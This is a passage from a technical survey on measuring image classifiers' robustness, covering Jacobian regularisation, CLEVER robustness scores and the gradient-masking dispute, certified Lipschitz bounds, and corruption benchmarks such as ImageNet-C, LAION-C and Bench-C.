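For each wrong class, divide the margin between the predicted class's logit and that class's logit by the length of the margin's gradient. The smallest result estimates the distance to the nearest error. Suppose the logits are 4 for "cat" and 3 for "dog", with Jacobian rows (3, 0) and (0, 4). The margin is 1 and its gradient is (3, −4), which has length 5, so the estimate is 0.2. Under the linear approximation, changing the inputs by −0.12 and 0.16 brings both logits to 3.64. For an l-infinity distance, the divisor is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, as in the FAB attack.

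Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, relate this estimate to the whole matrix. The length of the difference between two rows is at most √2 times the Frobenius norm, so

d ≥ (smallest margin) / (√2 ‖J‖_F).

In the example this gives 0.14, which is a lower bound only on the first-order estimate, so the real distance can be shorter. For the earlier curved margin 1 − 6d + 5.5d², the estimated distance is 0.17 and the margin reaches zero at 0.21, so the estimate is slightly too low. For the margin 1 − d − 5d², which falls more steeply as d grows, the estimate is 1 but the margin reaches zero at 0.36. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization*, call the ratio "linearized robustness" and accept that it holds only where the network is close to linear around the image.

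### Training for a small Jacobian

Jacobian regularisation adds a penalty on the Frobenius norm of the network's Jacobian to the training loss. Jakubovitz and Giryes applied it in a second phase, after ordinary training. They measured robustness mainly with DeepFool, an attack that treats the class borders as flat, moves to the nearest one and repeats this until the prediction changes. The table gives the average l2 norm of the change DeepFool needed, as a percentage of the image's l2 norm. Cross-Lipschitz regularisation penalises the differences between the rows of the Jacobian instead of the rows themselves.

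| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST distance | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.08% | 20.67% | 88.79% | 1.21% |
| Adversarial | 99.03% | 22.38% | 88.88% | 1.23% |
| Cross-Lipschitz | 98.64% | 29.03% | 88.91% | 2.08% |
| Jacobian | 98.44% | 34.24% | 89.16% | 3.42% |
| Jacobian and adversarial | 98% | 36.29% | 88.49% | 6.03% |

The Jacobian penalty nearly tripled the distance measured with DeepFool on CIFAR-10 without reducing clean accuracy. But adversarial training was a weak baseline in this comparison because it barely improved on ordinary training, and DeepFool relies on the same flat-border approximation that motivates the penalty. Jakubovitz and Giryes also tested FGSM and JSMA, which changes a few influential pixels, but they did not test PGD. The penalty gave the best results against FGSM, but against JSMA on MNIST it did worse than a penalty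 on the gradient of the loss.

On MNIST, the penalty reduced the average Frobenius norm of the Jacobian from 0.14 to 0.0315, a factor of 4.4, but increased the DeepFool distance by a factor of only 1.7. One likely reason is that the penalty also shrinks the logits, and therefore the margins between them. Adversarial training left the norm on clean images almost unchanged, at 0.141, but slightly increased the DeepFool distance.

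Computing the exact penalty takes one backward pass for each class. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, avoid this by combining the logits with a random vector v of length 1 and differentiating only the combination. For C classes, averaging over v gives

‖J‖_F² = C × average of ‖vJ‖².

With batches of 100 images, one random vector per image worked practically as well as the exact calculation, and training took about 1.3 times as long as usual on MNIST and up to twice as long in other cases. The next table compares the penalty with two standard ways to reduce overfitting, dropout and weight decay (which penalises large weights).

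| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST norm | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 98.9% | 32.9 | 76.8% | 115.1 |
| Weight decay | 99.2% | 4.6 | 77.8% | 29.4 |
| Dropout | 98.6% | 21.5 | 80.7% | 184.2 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0% | 1.1 | 75.4% | 4.0 |

Hoffman and colleagues tested the Jacobian penalty against random noise, PGD and the CW attack. On MNIST it improved robustness to all three, and it beat adversarial training against the two attacks. However, their adversarial training used FGSM with budgets of at most 0.01, or about 2.6/255, whereas the PGD attack could change each pixel by up to 32/255. On CIFAR-10 the penalty again helped against noise and CW, but results against strong PGD attacks were mixed when they combined it with adversarial training. On ImageNet, in a single run, it helped against both attacks but brought no visible improvement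 under random noise. This is surprising because the penalty is meant to reduce average sensitivity. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that the network already withstood such noise well.

They also found that CW failed on some images for their ResNet-18 networks, even at large distances, and they had not tuned its settings carefully. CW therefore probably missed adversarial examples, which would make the measured robustness too high. Both papers appeared before AutoAttack, and neither introduced an attack designed specifically for networks with a small Jacobian.

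Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, connect the penalty to adversarial training. With the cross-entropy loss L and an l2 budget ε, the first-order estimate of the worst loss is at most

L + ε/2 + ε‖J‖_F².

For an l-infinity budget ε, the first-order estimate of the worst-case loss is at most the original loss L plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of all entries in the Jacobian J. The suitable norm therefore depends on the threat model. Wu and Li found that penalties based on these norms could replace adversarial training on MNIST, the only dataset they tested. They multiply the penalty by an adjustable factor because they think it may be too strong at full strength. Because the derivation starts from a first-order estimate, the bound is not guaranteed to hold for the true worst-case loss.

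### The Jacobian norm and generalisation

Novak and colleagues tested whether the Jacobian predicts how well a network generalises, meaning how close its accuracy on new images comes to its accuracy on its training images. They trained thousands of fully connected networks on four image datasets, varying the size, optimiser and other settings. The main comparison included only networks that fitted the training set perfectly or almost perfectly. Networks with a larger average Jacobian norm on test images tended to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. Training on random labels, leaving out data augmentation and computing each update from the whole training set all increased both the norm and the gap.

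These results concern the Jacobian of the softmax probabilities. Novak and colleagues found the Jacobian of the logits less predictive. This may explain why dropout produced both the highest logit Jacobian norm and the best test accuracy in Hoffman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, although their networks also differed in being convolutional rather than fully connected.

The softmax version is less reliable for individual images. With two classes, the length of each row of the Jacobian is p(1 − p) times the length of the margin's gradient, where p is the probability of either class. This length is therefore tiny whenever the network is very confident, even if the answer is wrong. Novak and colleagues found misclassified images whose Jacobian norms were many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified images, although the images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified.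 They describe the norm as a measure of average sensitivity and ordinary generalisation, which they distinguish from adversarial robustness.

### CLEVER

A gradient at one point can't reveal a steeper slope nearby. A safe distance requires the local Lipschitz constant, the largest rate of change anywhere in a region around the image. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, prove that if the margin at x₀ is g(x₀) and L is the true Lipschitz constant of the margin within a radius R, then no change smaller than

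min( g(x₀) / L, R )

can make the wrong class overtake the predicted one. The margin falls by at most L per unit of distance, so it cannot reach zero any sooner.

Finding the true L would mean finding the largest gradient norm among infinitely many points. Weng and colleagues estimate it from samples and call the result the CLEVER score (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness). The procedure is as follows:

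1. Choose a wrong class and a radius R, which was 5 in their experiments.
2. Draw 1,024 random points within R of the image, compute the norm of the margin's gradient at each, and keep the largest.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are 500 such maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to them. This distribution has a finite upper end, which serves as the estimate of L.
5. Divide the margin at the original image by this estimate, and cap the result at R.
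6. For an untargeted score, repeat the procedure for every wrong class and take the smallest result.

Extreme value theory justifies step 4. Under suitable conditions, the maxima of large random samples follow one of three families of distributions, and the reverse Weibull family fits quantities with a finite upper limit. If the 500 maxima approach 10 without reaching it, the fitted upper limit might be 10, and an image with a margin of 2 would get a score of 2/10 = 0.2. The calculation takes 512,000 gradients for each combination of image and wrong class.

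Weng and colleagues compared the scores with the l2 changes found by the CW attack, which succeeded on every image. The following averages are for randomly chosen target classes.

| Network | CW distance | CLEVER score |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 0.372 | 0.146 |
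| MNIST, network with bounded activations | 1.923 | 2.565 |

A valid lower bound cannot exceed the size of an adversarial example that an attack has already found. On MNIST with bounded activations, the average score exceeds this size. On Inception-v3 the average is low enough, but individual scores exceeded the CW distance on 15–25% of images, depending on the target class. Weng and colleagues note that the excess was fairly small.

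The score can also rank networks differently than attacks do. Bounding the activations of the MNIST network raised its untargeted l2 score from 0.721 to 0.833 but reduced the change the CW attack needed from 1.500 to 1.337. On CIFAR-10, the same modification lowered both figures.

### The dispute over CLEVER

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that CLEVER's estimate of a robustness bound may not be a valid bound. His counterexample puts in front of an ordinary fragile network a staircase function that rounds each input value to one of, say, 255 levels. The output is constant on each step, and random samples almost surely miss the jumps. Every sampled gradient is therefore zero, and CLEVER scores the network as extremely robust.

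The theory behind CLEVER excludes functions with jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp. This gives the function a finite Lipschitz constant, but the samples still miss the ramps if they are narrow enough. On a large image, the ramps have to be extremely narrow, because a sample can reveal the slope if any one of its colour values falls on a ramp. Goodfellow added that rounding on a computer turns every non-constant function into a series of jumps, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this spoils the estimate.

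In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied that CLEVER uses logits and so avoids a saturated softmax, and that random sampling is likely to reach beyond a small region with masked gradients. They intend CLEVER for designers who know the whole network and can therefore use BPDA to ignore the staircase when computing gradients.

CLEVER with BPDA was tested on 100 ImageNet images with a 121-layer DenseNet. For random target classes, the average score was 0.356 without preprocessing, 0.262 when each colour value was first reduced to 3 bits, and 0.278 with JPEG compression. Neither preprocessing step raised the score, so CLEVER with BPDA did not falsely indicate that they were effective defences. The paper also introduces a second-order version that accounts for how quickly the gradient changes, but it too estimates a maximum from samples.

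The reply covers components that the tester knows about and can replace with a good approximation. It does not answer Goodfellow's main objection, which the Inception-v3 results support even without deliberate masking. The theorem also no longer applies under BPDA, because the gradients are not those of the network under test. For example, reducing colour values to 3 bits changes 31 to 0 but leaves 32 unchanged, so a change of one step can become a jump of 32 steps that the substitute gradient does not include.

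Masking can also lower the CLEVER score. The front end x + 0.001 sin(10,000x), described earlier as a possible model of masking, hardly changes the image but has slopes of up to 11. If CLEVER sampled these steep slopes, it would overestimate how fast the network's output changes over any useful distance and make the network look more fragile than it is.

### Certified Lipschitz bounds

A certified bound uses a number that is provably no smaller than the network's Lipschitz constant. One simple way to get such a number is to multiply the spectral norms of the layers' weight matrices. Suppose a network has three layers, each with a spectral norm of 10, and ReLU activations, which never increase distances. Its logits can then change by at most 1,000 times the l2 change in the input. The difference between two logits can change by at most √2 times as much, so if the top logit leads the next by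 2, the prediction is guaranteed not to change for input changes of l2 norm below about 0.0014.

The guarantee holds even when the gradients are poorly behaved, but the certified distance may be far shorter than the real one because the layers rarely all amplify the same change by their maximum amount. Overestimating L makes the certified distance unnecessarily short, whereas underestimating it can leave errors within the distance labelled safe. Sampling can underestimate L because a sampled maximum cannot exceed the true maximum. CLEVER tries to correct for this by fitting a distribution, but the correction isn't guaranteed to be large enough.

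Better certificates bound the slope only near a particular image. Weng and colleagues report that in 2018 useful guaranteed bounds existed only for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR, and that exactly verifying one input could take hours even for a network with a few hundred neurons. CLEVER could handle ImageNet networks because it produces an estimate without a guarantee.

### Three test cases

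Suppose a model takes one input, x, and its margin is 1 for every x below 0.51 and −1 from there on. At x = 0.5 the derivative is zero, so both norms of the Jacobian and the regularisation penalty are zero too. The margin divided by the gradient norm is infinite, and CLEVER would return its cap R. Yet there is an error 0.01 away. Ten inputs drawn uniformly at random from within 0.02 of x would include an error with 94% probability. BPDA helps only to the extent that its approximation is accurate. If the tester replaces the jump with a ramp 0.1 wide, the slope is −20 and the estimated distance is 0.05, five times the true distance. There is no finite Lipschitz constant across the jump, so a certified method could not guarantee any distance that crosses it.

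Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by ten leaves every decision and every adversarial example unchanged, but it makes the logit Jacobian and its norms ten times larger. The margin also grows tenfold, so the margin divided by the gradient norm stays the same, as does CLEVER, apart from sampling error.

The norm of the softmax Jacobian can fall when the norm of the logit Jacobian rises. With two classes and a margin of 1, p(1 − p) is 0.197. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises the margin to 10 and reduces p(1 − p) to 0.000045. The logit gradient is then ten times larger, but the softmax norm still falls by a factor of about 430. Comparing raw norms between networks is therefore unsafe unless their logits have similar scales.

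Hoffman and colleagues encountered this scaling problem with defensive distillation, which trains a network with its logits divided by a large number called the temperature. A network trained at a temperature of 100 seemed robust when they ran FGSM and PGD at a temperature of 1, where the softmax saturates, but was fragile when they ran the attacks at 100.

Finally, suppose someone brightens a 224 by 224 colour image by adding 0.1 to every colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. If no value reaches the upper limit, the l2 size of the change is

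0.1 × √(224 × 224 × 3) = 0.1 × √150,528 ≈ 38.8.

The brightness shift is 13 times as large as the l2 budget of 3 that is common in ImageNet attack tests. Spread evenly over the image, that budget would brighten each value by only 0.0077, or about 2/255. The shift is also 60 times as large as the average change that CW used to fool the ResNet-50 in the CLEVER experiments, although a person would still easily recognise the brightened picture.

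The l2 size of such a shift is a poor predictor of its effect because the effect depends so much on direction. To first order, brightening an image by adding 0.1 to every input value changes the margin by 0.1 times the sum of the entries in the margin's gradient. If half of the 150,528 entries are 0.01 and the other half are −0.01, they cancel and the margin stays the same. By the same estimate, an attacker who could change each value by 0.1 in either direction would lower the margin by about 150. Both changes can be computed from the full Jacobian, but its norms discard the directions that distinguish them.

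Even the full Jacobian may predict the network's output poorly at a distance of 38.8, because the network is unlikely to behave there as it does right next to the image. CLEVER with a radius of 5 does not sample that far out, and a certificate for a radius of 3 does not cover the shift. A tester can measure the effect directly by running the network once on the brightened image, which takes less computation than a single gradient.

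## How image corruptions are measured and how much accuracy they cost

Testing how fog or blur affects a network requires only foggy or blurred images with known labels, not gradients. Hendrycks and Dietterich made the standard set, ImageNet-C, by applying artificial corruptions to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

### The images in ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C has 15 types of corruption in four groups:

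- Noise: Gaussian noise, which appears in low light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, coloured specks that bit errors can cause.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness.
- Digital: changes in contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each type of corruption comes at five severities, from barely noticeable changes to nearly unrecognisable images. This gives 75 corrupted copies of every image, or 3.75 million in total. Some corruptions vary at random, so each foggy image has its own fog pattern. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the results as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also contains slight compression errors.

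Researchers may train a network on ImageNet and any other data, including images with different distortions such as uniform noise, but they should not train it on the 15 test corruptions. The benchmark is meant to measure robustness to corruptions that were not in the training data, and earlier studies had found that training on one type of blur was not enough to make a network robust to other types. For tuning, Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter on the lens and changes in colour saturation.

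### Corruption error and relative corruption error

Some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet, a network from 2012, has an average error rate of 92.3% under impulse noise but only 56.5% under brightness changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a network's errors by AlexNet's on the same images. If E_s is the network's error rate at severity s and A_s is AlexNet's, the corruption error for one type of corruption is

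CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅).

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors. A score of 100% means the network does as badly as AlexNet, and lower is better.

A network can have a low mCE just because it makes few errors on any image, corrupted or not. The relative corruption error measures only the additional errors, by subtracting each network's error rate on clean images at every severity:

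relative CE = [(E₁ − E_clean) + … + (E₅ − E_clean)] / [(A₁ − A_clean) + … + (A₅ − A_clean)].

The relative mCE is the average over the 15 types. The following invented error rates, all for one type of corruption, show how the two measures can give conflicting results.

| Network | Clean | Errors at severities 1 to 5 | CE | Relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 44% | 70, 80, 90, 95, 98% | 100% | 100% |
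| Network A | 24% | 30, 40, 50, 65, 80% | 61% | 68% |
| Network B | 40% | 42, 46, 54, 64, 76% | 65% | 38% |

Network A's error rates add up to 265 and AlexNet's to 433, so network A's corruption error is 265/433, or 61%. Subtracting the clean error five times leaves 265 − 120 = 145 for network A and 433 − 220 = 213 for AlexNet, which gives a relative error of 68%. Network A makes fewer errors than network B overall, but network B loses much less accuracy when the images get worse. Network A is the better choice in mild fog and network B is slightly better in the heaviest fog, but neither measure shows this.

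The relative measure is misleading unless the clean error is reported with it. A network that guesses at random among 1,000 classes is wrong 99.9% of the time on both clean and corrupted images, so its relative error is zero. The measure also becomes unstable where AlexNet lost little accuracy, as under JPEG compression, which raised its error rate by only about 17 points. On that corruption, SqueezeNet, a very small network, has a corruption error of 134% but a relative error of 229%.

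### From AlexNet to ResNet and beyond

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested several generations of networks, all trained only on clean ImageNet images.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% | 122.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7% | 103.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
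| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4% | 84.6% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE fell by 23 points while relative mCE rose slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better accuracy on clean images explained most of the improvement and that robustness had barely changed.

ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7% measures its errors relative to AlexNet's. Multiplying each of its corruption errors by AlexNet's average error for that corruption gives the actual error rates, which average about 61%. ResNet-50's accuracy thus falls from 76% on clean images to about 39% on corrupted ones, a loss of 37 points. The older AlexNet loses nearly as much, 35 points, falling from 56.5% to about 21%. ResNet-50 still classifies almost twice as many corrupted images correctly.

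DenseNet and ResNeXt, which combine more features from different parts of the network, lowered both measures. DenseNet-121 had a higher clean error than ResNet-50 but a lower mCE, so its advantage can't come from clean accuracy. Within each family, the larger network also did better on both. Shrinking a network had the opposite effect. A heavily pruned CondenseNet had an mCE of 84.6%, about the same as ResNet-18, although its clean error was lower.

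### ImageNet-P and flip probability

A network is hard to trust if its prediction changes between nearly identical frames, such as those from a slowly panning camera. ImageNet-P tests for this with sequences of more than 30 frames, each sequence made from one ImageNet validation image. The ten types of sequence are Gaussian noise, shot noise, motion blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, translation, rotation, tilt and scaling. In a translation sequence, for example, the image moves sideways by one pixel per frame.

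For m sequences of n frames each, the flip probability is

FP = (number of times the prediction changes between neighbouring frames) / (m × (n − 1)).

In noise sequences, each noisy frame is an independent variation of the same clean picture, so the tester instead compares every noisy frame with the clean one. A network's flip rate is its flip probability divided by AlexNet's, and the mean flip rate is the average over the ten types.

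When the picture gradually changes size, ResNet-18 has a flip probability of 15.6%, so it would change its answer almost five times on average in a sequence of 31 frames. AlexNet's flip probability is 23.5%. ResNet-18's flip rate, which is its flip probability divided by AlexNet's, is therefore 66%. Across all ten perturbation types, the mean flip rate is 72.8% for ResNet-18, 58.0% for ResNet-50 and 43.2% for ResNeXt-101.

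This measure can rank networks differently from mCE. VGG-19 has a higher mCE than ResNet-18 but a lower mean flip rate. A third measure, the top-5 distance, is how much the five most likely classes change order between frames. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network, improved VGG-19's mCE from 88.9% to 81.6% and its mean flip rate from 66.9% to 65.1%, but worsened its top-5 distance from 78.6% to 80.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that batch normalisation made the network less robust to these small changes, but this is true only by top-5 distance.

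### Augmentation and pretraining

Changing the training images also helped. Hendrycks and Dietterich report that a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary images and copies repainted in artistic styles had an mCE of 69.3%, down from 76.7%. The repainting makes surface texture a less reliable clue to the class. Later methods of data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images) greatly improved results on ImageNet-C. AugMix blends several randomly transformed copies of an image, and Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches.

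The next change was pretraining on very large collections of web images. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested 58 vision models, many of them pretrained this way. Average accuracy on ImageNet-C stayed near or above 60% and fell only slightly as the corruptions became more severe. Because web-trained models also differ from older ones in size and design, this comparison can't isolate the effect of the data.

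*DINOv3* (2025) presents a Meta model that learns from images without labels. In the paper's comparison, it has the best ImageNet-C robustness, ahead of its predecessor DINOv2 and of models trained on images with captions. The comparison covers only a selection of models, so others may be more robust. For the test, Meta trained a linear classifier on the model's output using clean ImageNet images. It selected the classifier's settings on the ImageNet validation set, which contains the uncorrupted originals of the ImageNet-C pictures, but this overlap probably makes little difference.

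### Whether synthetic corruptions predict performance on real images

All these scores come from artificial corruptions, but real photographs can differ from the training images in other ways. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) tested models on both synthetic changes and naturally occurring ones. Robustness to the synthetic changes was at most a weak predictor of robustness to the natural ones. Among the methods it examined, only training on more diverse data improved robustness to several natural shifts.

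Some synthetic corruptions predict natural robustness better than this overall result suggests. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) cites earlier evidence that robustness to synthetic blur is highly predictive of robustness to real blur. It also finds that some selections of corruptions predict natural robustness much better than others, and gives a method for assembling selections that predict it better than existing benchmarks do.

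These findings are compatible. Synthetic blur can plausibly stand in for the blur from a badly focused camera. But a new photograph of a chair may show an unfamiliar design from an unusual angle, and none of the 15 corruptions changes an object's design or the viewing angle. An mCE is therefore better evidence of a model's robustness to bad image quality than to unfamiliar scenes.

### When augmentations resemble the test corruptions

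Leaving the 15 test corruptions out of training doesn't guarantee that they are new to the network. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) reports on CIFAR-10 networks trained with several kinds of augmentation, none of which included motion blur. Geometric augmentations made the networks much better at classifying motion-blurred images, while colour augmentations did not help. The geometric augmentations overlaid shifted copies of the same picture, which looks much like motion blur.

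To measure such similarities, they fed 100 images into a trained network before and after a transformation and averaged the change in its last hidden layer. This average, f, describes the transformation as a list of numbers. The minimal sample distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is

MSD = min over sampled augmentations a of ‖ f(a) − average of f(c) over samples c of the corruption ‖.

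The distance is the minimum over 100,000 sampled augmentations, so it is small if even one of them closely resembles the corruption. Mintun and colleagues chose the minimum because networks can learn from rare examples. When they trained a network on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the mixture was impulse noise.

They then combined nine simple transformations in every possible way and trained a network with each of the 512 resulting augmentation methods. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between the distance and the network's error was above 0.6. Networks tended to do better on corruptions that resembled something in their training. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it varies so much between photographs that an average represents it poorly. AugMix, Patch Gaussian and AutoAugment, another widely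 used method, followed the same general trend.

Mintun and colleagues also built ImageNet-C̄ and its CIFAR-10 counterpart from corruptions that their measure places far from the original ones. Augmentation methods designed for robustness performed significantly worse on the new corruptions. Some still beat ordinary training, so part of their improvement was general. A lower mCE after augmentation therefore does not by itself show that a network will perform well on a corruption unlike the 15 in the test.

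### What the average hides

A single mCE can combine very different results. ResNet-50's error rate is 24% on clean images, but it averages about 32% under brightness changes and 77% under impulse noise, so accuracy drops by 8 and 53 percentage points respectively. A team whose cameras produce impulse noise would learn little from the network's mCE of 76.7%.

Dividing by AlexNet's errors can also hide which corruption does the most damage. ResNet-50's second-highest corruption error, 85%, is for elastic stretching, but its actual error rate there is about 55%, well below its rate for any of the three noise types. The corruption error is high because AlexNet's error rate on stretched images is relatively low.

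Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a remedy for one corruption can raise the average error across all of them. Cleaning the images with a denoising program before classification increased ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) from 76.7% to 82.1%. They suggest that the program removed fine detail from noise-free images, and that this outweighed the improvement on noisy ones. Such a program might still be useful for a camera that always produces noise, but the mean alone doesn't show this. The simplest solution is to also report the error rate for each corruption and severity, and to state the highest rate.

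### Corruptions for models trained on web images

The web has many blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similar pictures. A model trained on such data may do well on ImageNet-C because it was trained on these corruptions, so a good score may not show that it can handle new ones. Mintun and colleagues' mixture experiment suggests that a small share of such pictures in the training data could be enough to improve the score.

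Li and colleagues therefore made LAION-C, which uses six artificial distortions that should be rare even on the web. They applied each distortion at five intensities to 273 images from each of 16 broad classes, such as "bird" and "boat", producing about 131,000 test images. To check that the distorted images still contain enough information to classify, they fine-tuned a large web-trained model on ImageNet images with the same distortions.

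| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic: small pictures of similar colour replace tiles of the image | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines: bent line segments replace the image | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitch: parts of the image and its colours shift sideways | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard: brightness alternates between squares | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes: overlapping figures cover the image | 64.4% | 89.8% |
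| Stickers: patches from other images cover the image | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| None | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The fine-tuned scores show that the task is largely solvable, but they do not measure robustness to new distortions because the model was trained on all six.

Li and colleagues give several reasons to think that LAION-C is less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C. One is that models score lower on it. This is weak evidence, because the low scores are partly a result of how they tuned the distortions, which was so that either people or a contemporary vision model would do no better than chance at the highest intensity. Their comparison of image features is more direct evidence. The FID, a measure of how far apart two collections of images are in a network's internal features, is about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. Neither result shows how much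 of a model's ImageNet-C score comes from having trained on corrupted images. Measuring this would require two otherwise identical models, one trained with corrupted web images and one without.

Nineteen people also took the test. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a class. The best models did far better than the best person on stickers, geometric shapes and the luminance checkerboard. People and models were about equal on the other three distortions, and people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. Earlier studies had found that people did far better than models. Despite similar accuracy, people and models often made mistakes on different images, which suggests that they rely on different features.

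ImageNet-C remains a relevant test for someone who only wants to classify blurry photographs, even if the model saw blurry photographs in training. LAION-C is more informative about distortions that nobody anticipated, but its images are much less like those a working camera produces.

### Contrastive models in specialised domains

A contrastive vision-language model learns to match images with their captions. To classify an image, it turns the image and each possible label into embeddings, which are lists of numbers, and picks the label whose embedding is most similar to the image's. It therefore doesn't need training on the particular classes.

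Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, tested three such models (OpenAI's CLIP and Google's SigLIP and ALIGN) in six domains. For each domain, they gave the language model GPT-4o a description and a list of corruptions, asked it ten times to select the relevant ones, and used the majority choice for the test. GPT-4o never chose rain for medical images or artificial clouds for factory products. They then calculated the ImageNet-C measures with CLIP instead of AlexNet as the baseline, so a score of 1.00 is equal to CLIP's.

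| Domain | Model | Clean accuracy | CLIP's clean accuracy | mCE | Relative mCE | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | ALIGN | 86% | 74% | 1.05 | 10.39 | 0.91 |
| Driving | SigLIP | 80% | 74% | 1.09 | 5.94 | 0.88 |
| Medical images | ALIGN | 71% | 97% | 2.64 | 1.03 | 1.73 |
| Medical images | SigLIP | 59% | 97% | 3.42 | 0.99 | 2.47 |
| Facial expressions | ALIGN | 65% | 60% | 1.20 | 14.78 | 1.13 |
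| Facial expressions | SigLIP | 58% | 60% | 1.14 | 2.58 | 1.27 |

The medical task was to recognise the type of scan, such as a knee X-ray, not to diagnose a disease. SigLIP lost about as much accuracy as CLIP on this task, so its relative error is 0.99. Its mCE is 3.42 because it was wrong on 41% of clean images, compared with only 3% for CLIP. In driving, ALIGN was the most accurate model on clean images and changed its answers less often than CLIP, but it made slightly more errors on corrupted images. Its relative error is as high as 10.39 mainly because the measure divides by CLIP's accuracy loss, which was very small.

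CLIP had the lowest mCE in all six domains. However, Koddenbrock and colleagues used a large version of CLIP and base-sized versions of the other two models, so size may partly explain the ranking. In one passage, they also write that a higher input resolution makes CLIP less robust in every domain, but they measured a lower mCE at the higher resolution in all six.

Flip rates can be measured without labels, so they are useful where labelled images are scarce. Within each domain, a model's flip probability rose as its accuracy fell, with correlations between −0.79 and −1.00, so a team could use flips to see which corruptions reduce a given model's accuracy most. The driving results show that flips are less reliable for choosing between models.

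*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) uses another measure that needs no labels, the cosine similarity between a model's embeddings of an image before and after a change such as JPEG compression. It applies this measure to several versions of CLIP and to DINOv2. The measure also works for models that have no list of classes, for example when another program uses the embeddings to estimate depth. But like the norm of a Jacobian, it doesn't show whether the change crosses a boundary between classes.

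### Changed answers and lost confidence in Bench-C

Other vision-language models answer written questions about an image. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces Bench-C, which tests how image corruption affects these models' answers and confidence. Bench-C has 849 multiple-choice questions and applies 19 corruptions at five severities to each image, giving 80,655 corrupted versions.

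Sui and colleagues ran three small models on a pool of 4,000 questions and kept only those on which all three models' answers varied with the severity of the corruption. They then favoured questions with the most variation and the most diverse content. Many questions about charts, maps and web pages remained, because these depend on fine detail. Because of this selection, the results overstate how often corruption would cause errors on ordinary questions, but they make differences between models easier to see.

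The table shows six of the 13 models. "Same answer" is the share of corrupted images on which the model gave the same answer as on the clean image.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Change in accuracy (points) | Same answer | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 66.7% | −11.5 | 75.3% | −0.118 |
| Kimi-VL | 63.0% | −9.6 | 77.8% | −0.098 |
| Idefics3 | 56.1% | −9.4 | 70.7% | −0.101 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 46.5% | −4.9 | 80.0% | −0.049 |
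| Falcon2 | 44.1% | −4.0 | 73.7% | −0.058 |
| Emu3 | 35.2% | −4.1 | 79.6% | −0.057 |

Falcon2 lost the least accuracy of the 13 models but changed its answer on more than a quarter of the corrupted images. Accuracy can fall only slightly even when many answers change, because some wrong answers become right. Across all models, 12.0% of the answers went from right to wrong and 4.8% from wrong to right, so almost 17% changed between right and wrong while accuracy fell by only 7.2 points.

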